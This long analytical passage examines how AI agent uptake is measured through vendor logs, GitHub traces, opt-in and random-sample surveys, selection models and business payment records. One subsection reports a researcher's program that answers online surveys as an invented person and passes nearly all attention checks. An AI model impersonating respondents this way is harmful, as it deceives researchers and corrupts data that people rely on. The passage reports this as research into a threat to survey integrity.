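Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median is the better guide for forecasting ordinary use, while the 99.9th percentile shows what the most ambitious users already do.

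The longest turns then became shorter as the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. They lengthened again after Anthropic released a new model, according to the newsletter Latent Space (2026). New users joining can cause a fall like this even if no one hands over less work. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. If each group ran half the sessions, the overall rate would be about 30%. If newcomers' share grew to three-quarters, the rate would drop to about 25%.

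The difference between new and experienced users may reflect selection rather than learning. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These users may have been willing to trust an agent from the start, while more cautious users gave up or used it less. To separate learning from selection, Anthropic would need to publish how the heavy users behaved in their first 50 sessions.

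Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that go wrong more often. Either way, the rate of automatic approval is a poor measure of how much work goes unsupervised.

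On Anthropic's API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. In manual checks, the classifier's labels of "no human involvement" were nearly always right, but some of its labels of "human involvement" were wrong. This suggests that at least 27% of calls had no person involved. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, in software that Anthropic cannot observe, so some of that 27% may have had human oversight. Others came from tests, in which no real customer depended on the result. Anthropic also counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent, even if the system does not complete several steps without direction.

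For the latest edition of the Economic Index, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated autonomy from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, its agent for general work. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code. Because people can get the same article from a chatbot or an agent, a survey question about what they use AI for would not distinguish the two. The report also combines chat and Cowork in most of its results, so readers can't tell what share of Claude's users have moved from one to the other.

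This edition also replaced single-week samples with continuous sampling. Personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends. On the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An analyst who compared two single weeks could easily mistake calendar effects like these for a trend.

### One vendor's users are not another's

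Each company's logs record use only by the customers its product attracts. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a web browser with a built-in agent, published a study of agent use in 2025. Productivity and learning tasks dominated in that study, as Anthropic notes, whereas coding was by far the largest use on Anthropic's API. Both findings can be correct, since people who install a browser and companies that buy access to a model want different things, but neither measures the mix of agent work across the economy.

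Even within one company, the mix of tasks can differ widely between products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 research sessions, in which data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions on Claude and 48.1% on Claude Code. Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis. The log shows only the work researchers bring to Claude, so a forecaster who treated it as a record of all their work would overestimate the share spent on data analysis.

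OpenAI has the largest consumer user base, and its 2025 paper *How People Use ChatGPT* put weekly users at about 700 million, around a tenth of the world's adults. The paper classified messages automatically and found that most were unrelated to work. It offers little evidence about agents because it covers a chatbot, but it shows how a vendor with enough customers can convert a count of accounts into a share of the population, assuming that accounts correspond to people.

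### Microsoft's adjustment to whole populations

Microsoft has made the most ambitious attempt to get from one company's logs to national rates. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out the method, which combines data from Windows computers with outside estimates of device ownership and web traffic:

1. Among Windows users who share diagnostic data and were active for at least 90 minutes in a month, find the share g who visited an AI service such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.
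2. If the country's share of users who agree to send data, a, is below the world average A, replace g with g × a/A + G × (1 − a/A), where G is the world average for AI use.
3. Divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share to estimate all PCs and tablets, then divide by the population aged 15 to 64. This gives devices per person, r.
4. Convert r to a scale: d = 0.1 + 0.9 × (r − r_min)/(r_90 − r_min), where r_min is the lowest value in any country and r_90 is the 90th percentile.
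5. Multiply g by d to get D, the share of the population that uses AI on a PC or tablet.
6. Multiply D by the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in the country to get M, the share that uses AI on a phone.
7. Calculate the final rate as D + M − D × M, which subtracts people who use both.

Suppose 30% of a country's active Windows users visit AI sites, the world average is 20%, and the country's users agree to send data half as often as the average. Step 2 lowers the 30% to 25%. Suppose also that the country has 0.55 devices per person, the lowest value is 0.05, and the 90th percentile is 0.95. Then d is 0.6 and D is 15%. With equal mobile and desktop traffic, M is also 15%, and the final rate is 27.75%.

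The last step, which matters most here, assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues say that the two are probably correlated and that this could cause "a slight overestimation". In the example, the true rate would be 15% if everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, so the overestimate need not be slight.

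The earlier steps add other errors. The 90-minute rule excludes light Windows users, and the calculation then assumes that they use AI as often as heavier users. Step 4 produces a score that the method treats as the share of people with a computer. The country with the fewest devices gets a score of 10%, even if it has one device for every 20 people. At the top of the scale, someone with an office PC and a laptop at home counts as two devices. Where few users agree to send data, as in parts of Europe, the estimate is pulled towards the world average and depends less on the country's own data.

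The method's strength is that it detects changes in use quickly. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, the estimate for China rose from 8% to 20% within months. An annual survey would have recorded this change much later. However, Misra and colleagues warn that their data for China are incomplete.

The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reports that the worldwide rate in the newest edition rose from 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026 to 18.8% in the second. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives the US rate as 33.0%, well below the half of American adults who told Ipsos in March that they had used an AI service in the past week. AI users may be overrepresented among survey respondents, but the difference may also come from what Microsoft counts. Its 2025 list of AI services does not include the AI summaries in Google's search results, through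 which many Ipsos respondents reached Gemini. In *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), Microsoft concedes that the measure is imperfect but calls it the strongest available for comparing countries.

None of these rates measures agent use. The list is mostly chatbots, and a visit to ChatGPT's website counts the same whether the visitor asks for a recipe or sends an agent to book a flight. A programmer may also use a coding agent in a terminal without visiting any listed site.

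### Traces in public code

Coding agents leave evidence that researchers can examine without a vendor's permission. Programmers keep much open-source software on GitHub, which records every change to a project. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) catalogued the signs that agents leave there. Some agents add a "Co-authored-by" line, called a trailer, to the description of a commit (a recorded change). Others work in a branch, a separate copy of the code, whose name starts with the agent's name. Many read instructions from a file with a standard name.

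| Trace | Example | Matches on 20 October 2025 | Main ways to miss or miscount use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | Anthropic's address as co-author | 2.7 million | Developers can turn the signature off |
| Branch name | Begins with "codex/" | 2.1 million | Some agents do not create branches |
| Instruction file | CLAUDE.md | 110,000 | Nobody may be using the agent, or the file may be private |
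| Settings folder | .cursor | 98,300 | The same problems as instruction files |

A false positive occurs when a trace is present but no agent did any work. The coding agent Aider, for example, often takes instructions from a file called CONVENTIONS.md, a name that many projects also use for advice to human programmers. Even a file written for an agent shows only that someone prepared to use one. Robbes and colleagues estimated that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects had traces of coding agents in October 2025, but more than 40% of those projects had no traces in their commits. Less than about 9 to 11% of all projects therefore had a visible agent commit.

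False negatives are harder to count. Some agents never sign their work, some developers commit the agent's code under their own names, and some instruction files tell the agent not to sign. Robbes and colleagues estimate that 20% of projects with instruction or settings files keep all of those files out of the shared code. The true share of projects in which agents write code could therefore be above or below the published range, and the traces don't show which.

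Raw counts of traces are a poor way to compare agents. OpenAI's Codex had 4.4 million matches in October 2025 and Claude Code had 3 million, yet Robbes and colleagues found Claude Code in more projects. One probable reason is that Codex's work often carries both a branch name and a label, so a search can count it twice. A website that tracks agents through pull requests (proposals to merge a change) had no data on Claude Code, because the agent's normal workflow did not create pull requests until late September 2025.

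The share of projects with agent traces also differs from the share of programmers who use agents. If each of a project's ten contributors has a 2% chance of leaving an agent's trace, the project has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, chance of containing at least one. A project rate in the published range could therefore occur when very few developers use agents, or when many do but most of them hide their traces or work in private code. Public code is most useful for following change over time, if researchers keep updating their list of traces. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the share of projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, though part of such a rise could come from agents signing their work more often.

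### Turning accounts into people

Even a complete log of every AI product would count accounts, and the number of people behind them depends on two unknowns. Let A be the number of active accounts, s the average number of people who use each account, and m the average number of accounts each person uses. Then

number of users = A × s / m

Suppose vendors together report 40 million active agent accounts in a country with 160 million workers. If each user has two accounts and nobody shares, there are 20 million users, or 12.5% of workers. If users average 1.25 accounts and each account serves an average of 1.1 people, there are 35.2 million users, or 22%. Sharing is likely to be common in small firms, and programmers are likely to have multiple accounts because they often try rival tools. No single vendor can estimate the average number of accounts per user, because its records do not show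 which of its customers also pay a competitor.

Employers can measure use better, since they know their staff and can observe several products at once. Young cites figures from ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors employees' computers. Among AI users in its data, 57% spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools. In quarterly tracking of more than 120,000 workers, 82% of AI users kept using the tools from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% came to use them consistently as part of their work. This sample is also self-selected, because the firms chose to monitor their staff, but the figures still suggest that the number of active accounts is a poor measure of how much work has changed.

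Logs also do not reliably show who the users are. In a survey that Anthropic linked to the usage records of about 9,700 respondents, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude for other things, so an analyst who inferred people's jobs from their tasks would miss most of them. The respondents also differed from the wider workforce. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and 12% were women. Anthropic had invited a random sample of its users, but this excluded people without accounts, and the analysis left out infrequent users.

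### Agents that start on a schedule

In the cases discussed so far, a person starts each task. A company can also set an agent to run every night or whenever an e-mail arrives, and then the agent's activity no longer indicates how many people use it. Young says that his method does not work for such agents, because human activity falls in the same way whether people have successfully delegated work to the agent or stopped using it.

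For example, suppose 100 employees each start a reporting agent by hand every weekday, for a total of 500 runs a week. The company then schedules most of the reports, so employees start only 50 a week by hand. Young's method gives a warning when activity falls below 40% of its earlier level, so it would classify this drop to 10% as a relapse, even though agents were doing the same work with less human effort. A vendor that counted every run would see no change, while one that counted the people who had set up schedules might find a single user.

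Counting runs, by contrast, overstates use when an agent runs more often than it needs to. An agent that checks a server every minute generates 1,440 runs a day, nearly three times the weekly total for the reports. Anthropic's tool calls include automated checks of this kind, and the company can't always tell whether a call had a real purpose. Its study of Claude Code leaves out non-interactive use, although Anthropic describes such use as "a substantial share of activity". The best available logs therefore omit much of the use that comes closest to autonomous deployment.

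Young suggests recording whether the agent finished each piece of work without review, or whether a person accepted it, overrode it, took it over or abandoned it. This would work for scheduled agents too, and would serve forecasters of autonomous deployment better than a count of users. But Young has not implemented it, and few systems record whether someone later corrected an agent's output. Even the existing method has passed tests only on simulated data.

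Counting hours of agent work avoids the problem of counting users, but it doesn't measure uptake either. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. That ratio could double next year without any rise in the share of staff who use agents, because the share can't exceed 100%. Such a figure could be used directly to forecast computing demand or work done by AI, but not how many people or firms will adopt agents.

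### What vendors publish

A vendor also decides which statistics to publish. Companies often announce growth rates, which can sound impressive whatever the starting level. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reported that the number of customers who used credits under Microsoft's usage-based billing for its Copilot assistant grew by more than 75% in a quarter, and that credit use by agent features on GitHub more than doubled. A 75% rise could mean growth from 1,000 customers to 1,750, or from 100,000 to 175,000. Microsoft was also about to make usage-based billing the default for some customers, which could raise the first figure without any change in how people use Copilot. Payment and revenue records give an outside check on such announcements.

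Some vendors publish more than growth rates. Misra and colleagues gave their formulas and estimates for each country, so anyone can test how the assumptions affect the results, although outsiders still cannot check the underlying Windows data. Anthropic has gone further by letting outside researchers choose the questions. In spring 2026, it gave research groups from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR access to summaries of roughly 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, 2026). The contracts limited the company's review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and the researchers were free to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study, told the researchers which ones, and released the summary data to the public.

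This answers part of the objection about selective publication, but the researchers never saw the conversations and relied on Claude to sort them. They tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Anthropic's traffic. Anthropic says such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. The results were also percentages of conversations, which cannot be converted into a share of people or firms. Estimating that share would require vendors to publish how many distinct customers use agents in each country, and a survey of the whole population to establish how many of those customers had been counted more than once.

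## Whether known traits of respondents explain their enthusiasm

Weighting fails when agent use varies among people of the same age, job and employer, and the users among them are more willing to answer. A study of Microsoft's engineers gives good evidence that use varies this way. The evidence on willingness to answer comes mostly from surveys on other subjects, where government records supply the true figure.

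### Who tried a coding agent at Microsoft

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers while Microsoft was rolling out two coding agents, GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Their analysis of adoption covers only Copilot CLI and includes every employee with a software engineer's job title who had not used the tool before 5 January 2026. It excludes people who had access to Claude Code or had lost it, since they faced a different choice. Personnel records gave each engineer's rank and length of service, and logs showed who opened Copilot CLI in each week until 29 April. The data therefore include non-users and do not depend on survey responses.

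One model estimated the odds that an engineer who had not yet opened the tool would do so in a given week, allowing for differences between weeks and between divisions of the company. Another estimated the odds that an engineer who had opened it stayed, defined as using it on at least 5 of the first 14 days.

| Trait, compared with engineers who lack it | Odds of trying | Odds of staying |
|---|---|---|
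| Over a quarter of colleagues under the same manager's manager use the tool | +216% | +66% |
| Used Copilot in a code editor on more than 60 days in the previous 13 weeks | +83% | 12 to 15% lower |
| Direct manager uses the tool | +82% | +22% |
| At least a quarter of code-review partners use the tool | +54% | Similar rise |
| Created two or more pull requests a week | +34% | +31% |
| One rank above mid-level | +22% | About the same |
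| In first year at Microsoft | +11% | No clear difference |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and +216% means the odds are 3.16 times as high. If engineers with none of these traits had a 2% chance of first opening the tool in any given week, 28% of them would try it within 16 weeks. That share would be 30% for engineers in their first year, 44% for heavy users of Copilot in a code editor, and 63% for those surrounded by colleagues who used the tool throughout.

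All these engineers have the same occupation and employer, so weighting by occupation, industry or firm size would give them all the same weight. Rank and length of service, the closest traits in the study to age, made little difference. What an engineer's colleagues used and what the engineer had used before mattered most, and no government survey measures how either is distributed in the population.

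If half of the engineers were on teams with high use, where 63% had tried the tool, and half were on teams where 28% had, about 45% of all the engineers would have tried it. A poll that reached twice as many people from the high-use teams would report 51%, and weighting by job, rank and employer would not lower that figure. Polls that recruit through referrals, as JetBrains partly does, could easily reach too many people from such teams.

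However, the models hold the other traits constant. If older engineers tend to work in teams with little agent use, weighting by age would correct some of the difference between teams. The study also did not include age, sex or education as predictors. The study is good evidence that demographic weights would miss much of the variation in agent use, but it doesn't measure how much.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also cannot tell whether engineers copy their coworkers or whether similar people work together. This makes no difference to a pollster, because use is concentrated in certain teams either way. It matters a great deal for forecasting, because use in a few teams should spread to others if coworkers persuade each other, but may not if enthusiasts simply end up in the same teams.

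The other limits affect how far the results generalise. Microsoft is a software company whose engineers already had an AI assistant in their code editors. It also owns GitHub and employs the researchers. Excluding everyone who used the tool before January also removed some of the keenest users.

A survey about regular use of agents would need different weights from one about ever having used them. Engineers who had used Copilot in their editors were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to keep using it, perhaps because they had a familiar alternative. In the example above, suppose half of the engineers who try the tool with no previous Copilot use keep using it, so that 14% of all engineers with no previous use become regular users. If heavy Copilot users who try the tool have 15% lower odds of keeping it, 20% of all heavy Copilot users become regular users. Previous use therefore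 still predicts regular use, but less strongly than it predicts a first try.

The same researchers found that people who adopted either agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Because engineers chose whether to adopt, the researchers also compared weeks in which an engineer used an agent with weeks in which the same engineer did not. Output was 15% higher in weeks with three days of use and 50% higher in weeks with five or more. This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between adopters and others, but it can't produce an uptake rate, which depends on how many people never adopt.

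Researchers could also use Microsoft's logs to test whether agent users are more likely to answer surveys. Murphy-Hill and colleagues collected 609 responses from people who had attended an internal event on agents, but used them only as a source of comments that might explain the results. An employer with similar logs could survey all its engineers and compare agent use between those who answered and those who did not. This would show how large the bias is within one occupation at one firm.

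### Opt-in samples against official figures

Pew has tested opt-in samples against official figures several times. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) compared over 30,000 interviews from three online panels with 24 figures from high-quality government surveys. Before weighting, the average error was 8.4 percentage points. Weighting by age, sex, race, education and region reduced it to 7.6 points. The best method that also used political traits reduced it to 6 points, which removed only about 30% of the original error. The study did not test multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which needs a separate model for each question.

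The choice of traits mattered much more than the statistical method. Before weighting, the average error on questions about political participation, such as voting, was 22.3 points. Weighting by demographics reduced it to 19.4 points, and adding party, ideology, voter registration and religion reduced it to 10.6. Registration helped because it is closely related to voting.

Technology use was also hard to measure. The unweighted samples missed the share of adults who owned a tablet by 20 points, one of the four largest errors. Adjusting for political traits improved the technology estimates somewhat, presumably because those traits are related to other habits that distinguish people who join panels.

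Mercer and colleagues found that weighting increased the errors on questions about personal finances. The samples had too many graduates but also too many people on low incomes, so giving graduates less weight corrected the level of education but made the sample even poorer. Something similar could happen in surveys of agent use. If a panel has too many technology enthusiasts but too few people with jobs, the two errors partly cancel out in an estimate of agent use at work. Weighting by employment alone would remove only the error that lowers the estimate, leaving it too high.

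For a later comparison, with fieldwork in 2021, Pew Research Center weighted each sample on a longer list of 12 variables, including how often people went online, whether they volunteered and whether they were registered to vote. The three opt-in samples still had an average error of 5.8 points, compared with 2.6 for three random panels, according to Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Pew also found that the opt-in samples understated the share of adults who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12 points on average, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure AI use at work.

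The three random panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, even though their weights included voter registration and volunteering. The opt-in samples were within 3 points. People who agree to join a panel and keep answering its surveys seem to be more public-spirited than others with the same recorded traits. Whether they are also more interested in AI is unknown, but the turnout error shows that a sample drawn at random and weighted on many traits can still be unrepresentative on a trait that affects the result.

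A survey's accuracy on most subjects is a poor guide to its accuracy on technology. Pew Research Center (2015) compared results from its full random panel with results from only the members who answered online. Only nine of 406 items differed by 5 percentage points or more, and over two-thirds differed by no more than 1 point, but questions about the internet and technology showed substantial bias. The test examined the effect of excluding people who don't answer online, not the effect of relying on volunteers, and fewer Americans are offline now. It still weakens the argument that a panel must measure AI use well because it matches official figures on jobs and incomes.

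### Careless answers and rare behaviour

*Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that all these weighting methods assume respondents tell the truth. Some people in opt-in polls click through the questions to collect a reward, and many of them say yes to almost anything. In Pew's 2021 fieldwork, 8% of opt-in respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with 1 to 2% of respondents on the random panels.

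Such answers have little effect on estimates of common behaviour but can badly distort estimates of rare behaviour. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes an experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share rounds to zero. In another opt-in poll, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its random panel the same question.

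If p is the true rate of use and a share b of respondents say yes to everything, the reported rate is

reported rate = (1 − b) × p + b

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) provides realistic values for b. In an opt-in survey of 11,114 adults in November 2024, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions. Removing everyone who failed a commercial screening test lowered this share to 2%, and removing everyone who failed a set of trap questions lowered it to 1%. The table applies these shares to a common and a rare behaviour.

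| Respondents who say yes to everything | Reported rate when the truth is 50% | Reported rate when the truth is 5% | Share of the apparent 5% group who are bogus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (no screening) | 53.5% | 11.7% | 60% |
| 2% (commercial screening) | 51% | 6.9% | 29% |
| 1% (trap questions) | 50.5% | 6% | 17% |

Bogus answers distort the results of follow-up questions even more. Suppose 20% of real agent users let agents act without review. In the unscreened sample, 60% of the apparent users are bogus, and if they say yes to this question too, the poll would report 68%. Anyone using that figure to forecast autonomous deployment would be relying mainly on people who had not read the question.

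Weighting can't remove respondents who give false answers, partly because they also lie about their traits. In Mercer's survey, those who failed the trap questions were especially likely to say they were Hispanic or under 30. If a sample has too few young adults, weighting gives more influence to everyone who claims to be young, including those who are not.

Screening is better, but it has drawbacks. In response to trap questions, 18% of respondents claimed at least one impossible thing, such as having visited the International Space Station or used a social network that doesn't exist. The commercial test would have excluded nearly half of the sample. Matching respondents to a voter register made matters worse, because it removed many honest people who preferred not to give their names, and the share who said yes to nearly everything rose to 12%. Surveys about AI are even harder to screen,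 because a true enthusiast may honestly tick most of a list of tools and look like someone who ticks everything.

Polls with random samples recruited offline still contain some wrong answers, though Mercer describes them as generally immune to bogus respondents. In the March 2026 Ipsos poll for Epoch AI, 25 of 2,021 respondents claimed to have access to a paid subscription to "Clarity AI", compared with 44 for Claude. Clarity AI seems to be invented, since an earlier questionnaire, Blue Rose Research's *Broad AI usage questions with June 2025 pulse point*, lists "Clarity by Axiom AI" with the note "something fake".

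Those 25 are about 1.2% of the sample. Around 93 respondents said they had used an agent, so if all 25 were among them, they would make up more than a quarter of the apparent users. The real overlap is probably smaller. Most of the 25 said an employer or school paid, so some may have been guessing what their workplace provided. Epoch AI also removed a small set of invalid responses before its analysis.

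Epoch AI first said that nobody in the October poll chose the fictitious service. On 1 December it corrected this to say that, before delivering the data, Ipsos removes anyone who chooses it. The correction changed no results, but the number removed is not public, so outsiders can't use it to estimate how many careless answers remain.

### When an AI system fills in the survey

Screening tests were designed to catch careless people, so an AI system that answers carefully can pass them. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, the political scientist Sean Westwood (2025) describes a program he built to answer surveys as an invented person. It keeps its answers consistent with that person's age, education and income, and it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Each completed survey cost about five cents, while an RPS participant receives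 at least $1.65.

Such a program would not answer that it had visited the space station, so the trap questions that worked best for Pew would not stop it. In the 2024 survey, Mercer classified 1% of answers to an open question as probably written by AI. Those answers had a distinctive style, and he notes that he may have missed subtler ones. The figure is also two years old, from before agents that control a web browser became common.

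AI respondents could raise or lower estimates of agent use. Careless people tend to say yes, but an AI system answering as a retired teacher might say she has never used an agent, because that is the most likely answer. If many AI respondents gave typical answers for their invented traits, the results would look plausible and pass most checks while containing little information about real people. The owner of the AI system does use an agent, but one owner could supply hundreds of respondents. Random panels that recruit by post are better protected because each member has to receive a letter at a real address, although a member could still have an AI system answer the survey.

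### Epoch AI's two polls

Epoch AI asked similar questions in Blue Rose Research's online poll and, a few months later, in the random-sample poll by Ipsos. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports the online results.

| Used in the past week | Online poll, late 2025 | Random sample, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI service | About 57% | 50% |
| ChatGPT | 35% | 31% |
| Google Gemini | 24% | 21% |

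The 57% combines the published rates for men (59.8%) and women (54.4%). Every figure in the later poll is lower, even though AI use was growing and should have raised them. A separate random-sample survey supports the March level. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that about half of adults had used chatbots by February.

The online poll represents registered voters, while the random sample represents all adults, but this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If registered voters are 70% of adults and 57% of them use AI, the rate among other adults would have to be only 34% for the overall rate to be 50%. Unregistered adults tend to have lower incomes, which is associated with less AI use, but they also tend to be younger, and younger adults tend to use AI more.

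Suppose true use was 49% in late 2025, allowing for a little growth by March. For the online poll to show 57%, AI users would have to be about 1.4 times as likely as non-users to end up in it. If agent users were overrepresented to the same degree, a true rate of 5% would appear as 6.8%. Careless answers could explain part of the gap between 49% and 57%. If 7% of the sample claimed to use every service and Blue Rose did not remove them, the 49% would become 52.6%, nearly half the way to 57%. The rest would come from other differences, including AI users' greater willingness to take part.

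On this evidence, an online poll can measure general AI use reasonably well after weighting. The result is much less reassuring for agent use, because the earlier poll, Epoch AI's *Polling the Public on AI Usage*, had no questions about agents, and agent users may differ from the public more than chatbot users do.

The wording of the questions also affected the results more than the choice of sample. In November 2025, Blue Rose asked separately how often people used AI tools, and 38.9% said at least once or twice a week. That is 18 points below the result from the list of services, although Blue Rose weighted both to registered voters. Part of the difference is definitional, because someone who uses AI once a month may have used it last week. The list may also have reminded people of services they had used, as the European list of AI technologies may have done for firms.

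### Samples that begin or end with enthusiasts

Researchers who use public records instead of surveys also have to decide which traits to correct for. Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026), in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, studied GitHub projects in which coding agents had already created pull requests. They looked for signs that teams had adopted practices for directing agents, such as rule files or written specifications. At least one practice appeared in 65.3% of projects with more than 100 stars, which users give to projects they like.

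The most popular projects are only 2,807 of the 116,211 in the dataset, or 2.4%, so the researchers also sampled less popular ones and weighted each group by its share of the total. This gave an overall rate of 21.7%. A study of the most popular projects alone would have put the rate at 65.3%, about three times as high. The rate among the less popular projects must be about 20.6%, since 0.024 × 65.3% + 0.976 × 20.6% is 21.7%.

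The weighting corrects for popularity but not for early adoption. Every project in the dataset had agent activity before the end of July 2025, and the researchers looked for the practices in August 2026. Teams that took up agents early probably took up these practices early too, so Díaz and colleagues expect that 21.7% overstates the rate among all projects that now use agents. They do not correct for this because they would have to assume the size of the bias. For example, if later adopters were three times as numerous as early ones and half as likely to have these practices, the overall rate would be about 14%.

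Self-selection can also remove the heaviest users. In 2025, METR ran an experiment that randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that some developers declined to join a follow-up because they did not want to work without AI, and that 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. It concluded that its estimate of how much AI speeds up work was likely too low.

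The same thing would distort an estimate of uptake. If 40% of developers relied on agents and half of those refused to work without them, only 25% of the participants would be developers who rely on agents. Although a survey about AI may attract enthusiasts, a forecaster can't assume that every sample of volunteers exaggerates AI use, because enthusiasts will avoid an experiment that takes AI away.

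### Correcting for selection on agent use itself

When agent use itself affects who answers, researchers need a method that estimates this effect. The economist James Heckman published the best-known one in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979). A version for yes-or-no questions has two equations:

a person answers if a + u > 0
a person uses agents if b + v > 0

Here a and b depend on known traits such as age and job, while u and v stand for everything else that affects answering and agent use. In the model, u and v follow normal distributions with correlation θ. If θ is zero, weighting on the known traits is enough. If θ is positive, people who are unusually willing to answer are also unusually likely to use agents.

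Suppose 10% of people answer, 5% use agents and θ is 0.2. The rate among respondents would be 9.4%, nearly twice the true rate. But a true rate of 9.4% with θ at zero would produce the same responses. A researcher can tell these cases apart only with records on the people who did not answer and a trait that affects answering but has no direct effect on agent use. Such traits are hard to find. Free time makes people more likely to answer a survey, but it may also make them more likely to experiment with software. Without such a trait, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption of normal distributions.

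In *Polling at a Crossroads* (2024), the political scientist Michael Bailey argues that pollsters should create this trait themselves by randomising how hard they try to get an answer. For example, they could offer a larger payment or send more reminders to a random half of the people they invite. Because the split is random, the two halves should have the same true rate of agent use. If their reported rates differ, willingness to answer must be related to agent use, provided that the payment does not change what people say.

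In the example, suppose extra payment raises the response rate from 10% to 30%. The reported rate would fall from 9.4% to 7.6%, because the additional respondents are less enthusiastic. Researchers could then use the model to estimate θ from the fall and work back to the true 5%. Distinguishing this fall from chance would take about 2,000 respondents in each half, so at a 10% response rate they would need to invite about 20,000 people to the low-payment half alone. Each BTOS wave is already far larger than this, so the Census Bureau could randomise reminders at little extra cost. However, larger payments might attract people who answer carelessly for the money.

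Opt-in polls can use a weaker version. A panel company could invite half of its members to a survey about AI and the other half to one about daily life, then ask both groups the same questions. Higher agent use among those who responded to the AI invitation would show that the topic attracted users. But the experiment could correct only for selection among panel members, not for how they differ from people who never join panels.

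Following up the people who did not answer requires fewer assumptions. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz described the method in *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys* (1946). Researchers draw a random sample of those who ignored the survey and pursue them by telephone or in person. If a share r answered at first, with a rate of p₁, and the follow-up finds a rate of p₂, then

estimate = r × p₁ + (1 − r) × p₂

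The estimate is 5% when r is 10%, p₁ is 9.4% and p₂ is 4.5%. A follow-up of 500 people would give a margin of error of about 1.6 points if all 500 answered, but many would refuse again. If half did, the survey would still provide no information about 45% of the population, and Manski's bounds would be 45 points apart instead of 90. The method also needs a list of everyone invited, which opt-in polls lack.

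## What payment, company and government records show beside the surveys

People who ignore surveys still appear in records of payments, wages and hiring, so researchers can use these records to check surveys. But the records have gaps too. Each set covers only one company's customers, or only behaviour that someone had a reason to record, and nobody designed any of them to count agents.

### What businesses pay for

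Ramp provides American businesses with corporate cards and bill-payment software, and its AI Index uses transactions from more than 85,000 of them. Software reads the merchant's name and the line items on each receipt or bill. A business counts as an adopter in any month when it pays any amount for an AI product or service. In September 2026, 55.9% of the businesses were adopters, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives 56.8% for October.

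The table compares Ramp's rates with the BTOS rates for about the same dates. The first three rows come from Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) and *Business Spending Report Summer 2026* (2026).

| Month | Ramp customers that paid for AI | Businesses that used AI, BTOS |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 46.6% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 50.4% | 18.9% |
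| July 2026 | 55.7% | 21.6% |
| September 2026 | 55.9% | 24.6% |

Ramp has long argued that the gap exists because the Census Bureau undercounts. As some evidence for this, Ramp reports that when the bureau tested its old question in interviews, some respondents first answered no and then described using AI for hiring or accounting. But the bureau has since broadened the question, and the gap is still about 31 points. The bureau's figure ought to be higher than Ramp's, because a business can use AI without paying for it.

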